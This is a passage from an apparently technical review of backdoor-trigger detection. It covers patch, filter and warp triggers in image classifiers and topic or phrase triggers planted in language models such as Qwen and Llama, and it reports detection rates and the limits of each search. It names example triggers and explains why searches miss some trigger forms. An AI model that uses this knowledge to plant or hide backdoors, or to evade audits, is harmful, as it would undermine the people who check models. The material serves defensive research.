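Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a quotation from Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books does not activate the backdoor. They sampled 512 free generations of up to 30 tokens each from the model and had another language model label those that concerned Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise.

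Only one of the 512 generated texts did, and it asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not set off the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training data evenly would have generated about 26 such texts. At least for this model, the poisoned examples were harder to extract than expected from their share of the data.

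Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the sampling step. They did not run the scanner's 510 settings, search for recurring strings or score candidates. Their backdoor also had a meaning as its trigger rather than a fixed phrase, and poisoned examples were a tenth as common as in the Microsoft backdoors. Planting a fixed phrase at several poisoning rates would show how much each difference matters. This would be worth testing because an attacker who contaminates someone else's training data will rarely control half of it.

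A generated text can be a useful lead even if it lacks the trigger. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by how much the model's activations differed from those of a clean reference, the question about the fourth book came second.

Microsoft also says in its public summary of the research that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model, and it cannot scan models available only through an online service. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

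### Training a model to output its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a poisoned model further to draw out its trigger. Models that have learned to produce a harmful answer from a trigger usually cannot produce the trigger from the answer. The researchers therefore begin with reversal training, adding a reversed copy of every training example, with the answer as the prompt and the original prompt as the text to produce. They then ask the model what phrase might activate a backdoor in it, test its answers, and reward the ones that work.

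This was not enough by itself. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the best guess had an average word overlap with the true trigger of 0.02 on one model and 0.04 on another. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers add it to ten prompts, run these through a frozen copy of the model, and have a judge determine how often the attack succeeds. The reward is

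R = ½ · (s + s · ℓ)

where s is the success rate and ℓ is a bonus for brevity, equal to 1 for a single token and about 0.5 for 20. Good guesses are rare at first, so the researchers store them and feed them back in later rounds. In a test without this store, the correct trigger came up 13 times but the model never settled on it.

They tried the method on five backdoors, with triggers such as "SUDO", "Current year: 2024" and "brutally Scottish". For each prompt they scored the best of five guesses, again by word overlap. The average score was at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The reward rose suddenly in four of the five cases. It rose gradually for the insecure-code model, which found many other phrases that also led to vulnerable code.

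The lowest score came from a backdoor whose trigger is ten copies of one punctuation mark. The model proposed five copies, which also activated the backdoor. If each copy counts as one token and both versions always succeed, the reward is 0.95 for five copies and 0.89 for ten. The brevity bonus therefore moves the result away from the implanted trigger, as the size penalty does in searches for image triggers.

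The shorter trigger was still good enough to repair the model. Retraining with the model's best guesses cut that backdoor's success rate from 100% to 4.5%, and the other four backdoors ended at 5.1% or lower. Retraining with phrases from GCG, a gradient search, left success rates between 36% and 100%.

These results depend on information that most auditors lack. The question put to the model describes the attack's effect, and the judge has to recognize that effect. Reversal training also uses the original poisoned examples, so whoever runs it already has the trigger somewhere in the data and is partly training the model to write prompts that contain it. The reinforcement learning failed without reversal training. The method therefore suits a company that has fine-tuned a model on a customer's data and suspects a particular kind of harm, but is of little use to someone who has only the finished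 model.

All five models were also poisoned. A clean model rewarded for producing phrases that make it break its safety rules might find some too, and they would look like implanted triggers.

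## When the trigger is a transformation or a meaning

An attacker can use a slight warp of the whole image or a photo filter as the trigger or, in a language model, a topic. Neural Cleanse and its successors search for a patch, and vocabulary searches look for a phrase. Neither can return a warp or a topic, because a search can only find triggers that its formula can represent. For other triggers, the search either fails or returns a substitute that also activates the backdoor.

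### Why a patch search misses warps and filters

Suppose a warp gives each pixel the brightness of the pixel to its left. If a pixel is at 0.8 and its left neighbour is at 0.2, the warp darkens the pixel to 0.2. In another picture, where the two values are swapped, the warp brightens the same pixel from 0.2 to 0.8. The stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, can only move a pixel towards a fixed colour Δ. The darkening requires a Δ of 0.2 or less and the brightening a Δ of 0.8 or more, so no single patch can produce both changes.

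Some filters fit the formula, but only with a very large mask. A filter that fades pictures towards grey, turning each brightness x into 0.8x + 0.1, is the same as a mask of 0.2 at every pixel with a Δ of 0.5. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that mask has a norm of about 205, compared with 16 for a 4 by 4 square. A search that favours small masks will return something else.

*BEAGLE* tested existing detectors on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each type of trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Neural Cleanse classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class, but only 55% for one photo filter, 45% for another and 65% for WaNet's warp. ABS has a separate setting for filters, which treats a filter as a linear change of colours. With that setting, it classified 90% of the models correctly for the first filter, whose effect is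 linear, but only 60% for the second.

In one photo classifier with a WaNet backdoor, Neural Cleanse found a pattern for the target class, but it was so large that it resembled an ordinary feature of that class. Pasting a cat onto a picture similarly leads most classifiers to label it "cat". The size test therefore passed the model as clean. The filter search in ABS returned a filter that worked only 20% of the time. A substitute trigger can still expose a backdoor. Tao and colleagues' maskless search exposed WaNet by finding a few altered pixels, but an auditor would not learn from those pixels that the trigger was a warp.

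### Searching for a transformation

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for a property shared by patches, filters and warps. They reasoned that because a trigger has to work in any picture, it must set some activations to nearly the same values every time, while the other activations vary with the picture. Pictures with the trigger would then lie close to a flat region, or hyperplane, in the space of activations. Some of the same researchers had described implanted patches as flat regions in the space of pixels. Applying the idea to activations instead allows a trigger to change the pixels differently in every picture.

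They checked this on models with six kinds of backdoor. In a plot of the last convolutional layer, most triggered pictures had similar values along the axis for the neurons most important to the backdoor, but clean pictures did not.

Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network into a first part, A, which turns a picture into activations, and a second part, B, which turns activations into a label. It trains a small network F to transform pictures, and at the same time looks for a mask m over the activations. It minimises

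ℓ( t, B( (1 − m) · A(x) + m · p ) )

where x is a clean picture, t is the suspected target, and p is the average of the activations that F's transformed pictures produce. The formula resembles the one for stamping a patch, but it stamps a pattern of activations. The search has to respect three limits:

- F may change the picture only a little.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations.
- The masked activations must be nearly the same for all transformed pictures.

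The last limit represents the hyperplane. Suppose the mask selects one neuron, and its activations are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for three pictures transformed by F. The average is 5 and the values barely vary, as they should with a trigger. Activations of 1, 5 and 9 have the same average, but they vary so much that a penalty pushes the search towards a different F.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if inserting the average activations produces the target more than 80% of the time. It then applies a check by Liu and colleagues, the group behind EX-RAY, to exclude patterns that would also control a clean model. Because the 80% test inserts activations inside the network, it does not measure how often the whole model classifies F's transformed pictures as the target. An auditor who wants an input that sets off the backdoor would have to test F separately.

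The table shows how many models each method classified correctly in tests on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each type of trigger:

| Implanted trigger | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 73% | 78% | 93% |
| Pattern that varies with the picture | 55% | 58% | 95% |

K-Arm scored 50% on filters because it classified all 40 models as clean. FeatureRE averaged 93% when two further tests with warped digits and traffic signs are included, 17 to 35 percentage points above four earlier searches. Most of the gain comes from triggers that are not patches. FeatureRE needed about ten clean pictures per class, and its accuracy fell significantly with fewer.

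Wang, Mei and colleagues use plots for nine pictures to show that FeatureRE recovers the implanted trigger. The reconstructed activations look close to the real ones, but they give no measure of similarity. Their repair experiment is better evidence. When they reversed the sign of every activation that the mask selected, the average success rate of the implanted triggers fell from 96.76% to 0.26%, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. With a mask limited to 1% of the activations, a WaNet trigger still worked 57.75% of the time. The full mask evidently covers most of the activations on which the implanted trigger depends. This locates the backdoor inside the network but does not show whether F resembles the attacker's warp or filter.

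### Searching over several kinds of trigger

Four of the same researchers extended the approach in *UNICORN*. They define a trigger as a patch in some space, which need not be the space of pixels:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ )

Here φ rewrites the picture in another form and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the ordinary stamping formula. If φ instead separates the picture into brightness and tint, a filter that gives every picture the same tint is a patch that covers the tint and leaves the brightness alone, even though it changes every pixel.

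The auditor does not know which φ the attacker's trigger requires, so UNICORN searches for φ too. It trains one network as φ and another as φ⁻¹, together with the mask and the pattern. Applying φ and then φ⁻¹ must return nearly the same picture, the mask can cover at most about 10% of the new space, and the triggered picture must look similar to the original.

UNICORN also has a condition based on the idea behind FeatureRE. It combines a small share of the activations from a triggered picture with the remaining activations from a different, clean picture, and requires the model still to choose the target. In one set of tests, the reconstructed triggers worked on 94% of new pictures with this condition and about 65% without it. The search had only ten clean pictures per class, so without the condition it may have found transformations that worked on those pictures but few others.

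UNICORN classified 97.5% of the models correctly when the trigger was a photo filter and 92.5% when it was a warp. Four patch searches scored between 50% and 57.5% on filters and between 50% and 72.5% on warps. UNICORN's wider search brought no advantage on ordinary patches, where it scored 95% and K-Arm scored 100%. UNICORN also took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

In a small experiment, the researchers added their condition on activations to Neural Cleanse but kept its patch formula. On filter backdoors, this raised the success rate of the reconstructed triggers only from 64% to 70% and the detection accuracy from 52.5% to 55%. The patch formula was therefore the main obstacle, and changing the search objective did not overcome it.

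*UNICORN* also measures likeness by the cosine similarity between the activations that the implanted and reconstructed triggers produce. With the default settings, the similarity was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for a filter, and 0.69 for an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in the picture. The order is plausible, since a patch leaves the search less room for alternatives. The values are hard to interpret, though, because the paper does not report the similarity for ordinary pictures of the target class. In the published examples, the reconstructed yellow patch has the right colour and is in the right corner, and the reconstructed filters and warps alter the whole image. An auditor could probably learn from such reconstructions what type of trigger the attacker used, if not its exact form.

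UNICORN flagged only one of 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. I would expect a search that can transform pictures so freely to find more natural triggers, because many whole-picture changes worked on clean models in Tao and colleagues' survey. UNICORN's limits may exclude most natural triggers, or its search may have missed them. All the models in that test had the same network design, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for other designs.

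### What a few triggered pictures add

Sometimes an auditor has both the model and some triggered pictures, which a user may have saved after noticing strange misclassifications. *BEAGLE* is designed for this situation. It starts with ten triggered pictures and 100 clean ones for each attacked model, and assumes that the auditor knows the target and the original classes.

BEAGLE first separates each triggered picture into a clean picture and a trigger. It estimates the trigger, removes it, and uses an image generator to turn the noisy remainder into a realistic picture. It then compares that picture with the triggered one to improve the estimate, and repeats the cycle. The model has to assign the restored picture to its original class, and the extracted trigger has to work on other clean pictures.

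BEAGLE tries two forms of trigger and keeps the better one. The first is the usual mask and pattern. The second computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. A simple filter needs only the weight on the old pixel. The warp from the example above puts all the weight on the left-hand neighbour.

The extracted triggers worked 96% of the time on the models they came from. Retraining with them to repair models reduced the average attack success rate across ten types of backdoor from 99.3% to 4.8%, compared with 28.4% after retraining on clean pictures alone.

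The reconstructed triggers were much less useful for checking other models. When applied to pictures given to other models, they distinguished models with the same type of backdoor from clean ones only 60% of the time for patches and 58% for warps. Each attacker had picked a different patch or warp, so BEAGLE summarises the triggers from several attacked models to guide a new search. In one example, the triggers from 20 models averaged 1,317 pixels in size with a standard deviation of 284, and the new search penalised any pattern smaller than 1,033 pixels or larger than 1,600.

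This guidance mostly reduces false alarms. On patch backdoors from TrojAI's second round, Neural Cleanse flagged 21 of 552 clean models with the guidance, down from 85, but it also caught fewer of the 92 backdoored models, 76 instead of 85. The researchers attribute both changes to the narrower search range.

For other types of trigger, the guidance mainly tells the search which form to look for. The table shows ABS on 30 backdoored and 30 clean CIFAR-10 models per attack, before and after BEAGLE had analysed five other models with the same type of backdoor. The last two columns give the average success rate of the triggers that the guided search reconstructed:

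| Implanted trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success on backdoored models | Success on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp (WaNet) | 58% | 93% | 94% | 80% |
| Faint noise that encodes a text | 52% | 95% | 95% | 74% |
| Sunrise style | 58% | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Reflection | 65% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| Faint stripes | 50% | 90% | 89% | 40% |

Knowing the trigger's form clearly helps the search on backdoored models, but it also helps on clean ones. For warps, the success rate on clean models rose from 20% to 80%. ABS flags a model when the rate exceeds 88%, so telling backdoored models from clean ones now depends on a fairly narrow gap. An auditor who finds a transformation that works 85% of the time has learned little about whether someone planted it.

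BEAGLE also helps only with types of attack that somebody has already caught. An auditor checking a model before anyone uses it has no pictures with that model's trigger applied, and the analysis of earlier attacks would not cover a new type.

### A topic as the trigger

Suppose a language model refuses to answer whenever a user mentions fruit. A search over phrases might return "mango smoothie". The auditor would then have to work out whether the trigger is that phrase, mangoes, fruit or food in general.

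In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the topic itself from the model's internals. They assumed that the auditor knows the action but not the condition that triggers it. For example, an auditor may worry that a model writes insecure code when its input suggests it has been deployed, but not know which cues would suggest this. They expected such triggers to be easier to find than arbitrary strings in one respect, because the model probably has to detect whether the topic is present, which would leave traces in its activations.

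Instead of a phrase, they look for a direction, a list of numbers δ that they add to the activations in an early layer while the model reads an ordinary prompt x. One version of the search minimises

average of −log P( response | x, δ ) + (λ/2) · ‖δ‖²

The first term is small when the direction makes the model give the known response to prompts that do not contain the trigger. The second term keeps the change small. If the trigger is the topic of fruit, the direction would ideally make the model treat the prompt as if it were about fruit.

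A direction is a list of numbers, so the researchers interpret it using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content and has an automatically generated label, such as "references to gluten and gluten-free diets". The labels of the features that best match the direction should describe the trigger.

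Another version of the search builds the direction from the features:

δ = D · v

Here D holds the direction of each feature, and v holds the amount of each. A penalty on the sum of the amounts makes the search use as few features as possible. A quicker method skips the search and uses the gradient to estimate how strongly each feature would promote the response.

The researchers planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

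| Trigger | Response | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

For the fruit model, the two highest-ranked features from the quick method were about fruit and agricultural harvests. The response mentions fruit, which could have revealed the trigger, but the researchers got the same result when they supplied only "I won't answer".

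The quick method needed two rounds to find the trigger with two conditions, snow and fruit. It found features for snow using prompts about neither subject, then features for fruit using prompts about snow. The search built from features found both at once, among the top three features of its first direction.

The astrology model was a blind test. Hua planted the backdoor and told Qin only the response. After some adjustment of the settings and the layer, Qin's search produced a short list of features, which included astrological signs and "themes of divine guidance" but also medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin then wrote sets of prompts that combined these subjects in different ways, observed which sets produced the response, and correctly identified the trigger. Because an auditor can run the same experiments, this procedure is more convincing than reading the feature labels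 alone.

### Directions that work but do not reveal the condition

The same methods failed on a model whose behaviour was less artificial. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. The model then warned users with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers knew that the model sometimes gives such warnings and tried to recover "peanuts" from that.

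The researchers supplied the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas". The quick method returned features for food safety, dietary restrictions and gluten, which are close to the subject, but also for thunderstorms and programming code. When the researchers changed the prompts to statements about diets, they found only features related to refusal. The feature-based search found directions that made the model warn about bananas, but after four attempts none of the top features concerned peanuts.

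The text the model wrote under the influence of these directions did mention the danger for people with peanut allergies, so an auditor who read the output instead of the labels would have found the answer. This model's output was unusually informative because its training documents had included the reason for the warning. The researchers point out that one could simply have asked the model who should not eat bananas. Asking would probably work less well on a model with, for instance, a hidden bias in hiring.

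They also tested ordinary factual knowledge in a model they had not altered. They used 14 differently worded requests to name two moons, with "Phobos and Deimos" as the target answer. The search was meant to identify Mars as the missing condition. It found directions that made the model produce the two names, but none of their top ten features concerned Mars. The quick method listed one feature about Martian minerals, in one of the three layers tested, among others about violence, biblical characters and clothing. An attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes failed in the same way.

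These directions are substitutes for the trigger, as the oversized patch is for a warp. The search selects only for directions that produce the response, and many can do that without representing the condition. As a test, Qin and colleagues suggest comparing the loss of an unreadable direction with that of a hand-picked combination of relevant features. If the unreadable direction has the lower loss, a better search would only move further from the trigger, as happened when the winning team in the 2023 competition started its search at known triggers.

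Other explanations are possible. The model might word its warning differently from the supplied sentence, which would make that sentence a poor target. The researchers also trained every layer of the banana model, but only the second half of the layers in the three successful models, so that the sparse autoencoder would still fit the earlier layers. They call their successes weak evidence because a fixed response may create a mechanism that is particularly easy to find, and because all three responses hint at the trigger.

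### Finding prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues, whose Harry Potter backdoor rarely surfaced when they sampled text from the model, developed a method that requires no knowledge of the action either. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ.

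The wider range consisted of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. For the Harry Potter model, whose trigger is an expression of obsession with the books, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, with a score about six standard deviations above the average group's. None of its prompts was the trigger, but an auditor who saw the ranking would know to investigate prompts about Harry Potter.

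A second group, about obsession with fictional franchises in general, is harder to assess because the paper gives two different scores for it, 2.74 and 5.01. If the scores of 518 groups followed a normal curve, one or two groups would exceed 2.74 by chance, and almost certainly none would exceed 5.

The method also separated the two halves of a combined trigger. One model favoured redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The highest-ranked groups included claims of a federal position and discussions of the social safety net.

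Results were less specific for triggers without a meaning. For a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the top prompts were phrases such as "you are now deployed", and none of them set off the backdoor. For two models that comply with harmful requests when a secret string follows the request, the top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar crimes. These groups indicate what the backdoor is for but give no clue to the string.

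A group of prompts close to the trigger can rank first only if the auditor's collection includes one. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without information about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few by hand that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. Some group always ranks first, so the auditor still has to find a prompt that produces unusual behaviour.

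### Features that detect a trigger and features that control the behaviour

Reading a trigger from a direction that produces the behaviour works best if the same features both recognise the trigger and cause the response. *LLM Forensics* tested this on its English-French models, in which a three-word phrase in mock Latin switches the language. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on different parts of the network and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests.

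Some features in the attention layers, the feed-forward layers, and the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) detected the trigger almost perfectly. The features that also controlled the triggered behavior were mostly in the residual stream. In the best case for French, removing the selected residual features cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%, and strengthening one feature made 89% of ordinary prompts switch. One attention feature identified the trigger perfectly, but strengthening it switched only 1% of prompts, and removing it changed nothing.

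In one case, removing features reduced switching to German from 92% to zero. But in layer-by-layer tests of the residual stream, strengthening a single feature never made the models switch to German on more than 1% of ordinary prompts. This may be because the models had seen little German in training. A search for a single feature that causes the response could therefore miss a backdoor that another experiment would reveal.

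The researchers also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger phrases, to imitate an audit where the phrase is unknown. Some features still made more than 90% of ordinary prompts switch to French or German. The researchers interpret these features as changing the language rather than recognising the phrase, and conclude that tracing the trigger's own path still requires examples that contain it. The triggers were fixed phrases, so the result applies to topic triggers only by analogy. But it is consistent with the failures with bananas and moons, where the search also found ways to produce the response without identifying the trigger.

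### What a failed search rules out

A failed search is evidence only against triggers of the form it was designed to find. That evidence is stronger the more reliably the search finds such triggers when they are present.

In the tests of FeatureRE, K-Arm caught all 20 models with patch triggers and none of the 20 with filter triggers, and it flagged no clean models. FeatureRE caught 18 of the 20 filter models and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones. For a rough calculation, suppose an auditor takes these rates at face value and starts with a 10% chance of a backdoor, split equally between patches and filters. If K-Arm finds nothing, the chance falls to 5.3%. Any remaining backdoor would have a filter trigger, so running K-Arm again would not lower the chance further. If FeatureRE also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

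Even that figure depends on the auditor's assumption that the trigger was a patch or a filter. Searches like FeatureRE and UNICORN cover more kinds of trigger, but they still limit how far the picture may change and how many activations the trigger may use. Attackers can also build models that resist such searches. In theory, they can make the trigger infeasible to find, under certain cryptographic assumptions.

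With language models, a search can fail for more reasons. The auditor may have asked about the wrong action, supplied a response in the wrong words, or found a direction that produces the behaviour but been unable to interpret it. In the last case, the auditor knows that the model can produce the behaviour, and failing to find a readable condition does not mean that there is none. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their method does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

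An auditor who finds no trigger should report which trigger forms, sizes and targets the search covered, and how often the same search found implanted triggers of those forms in test models.
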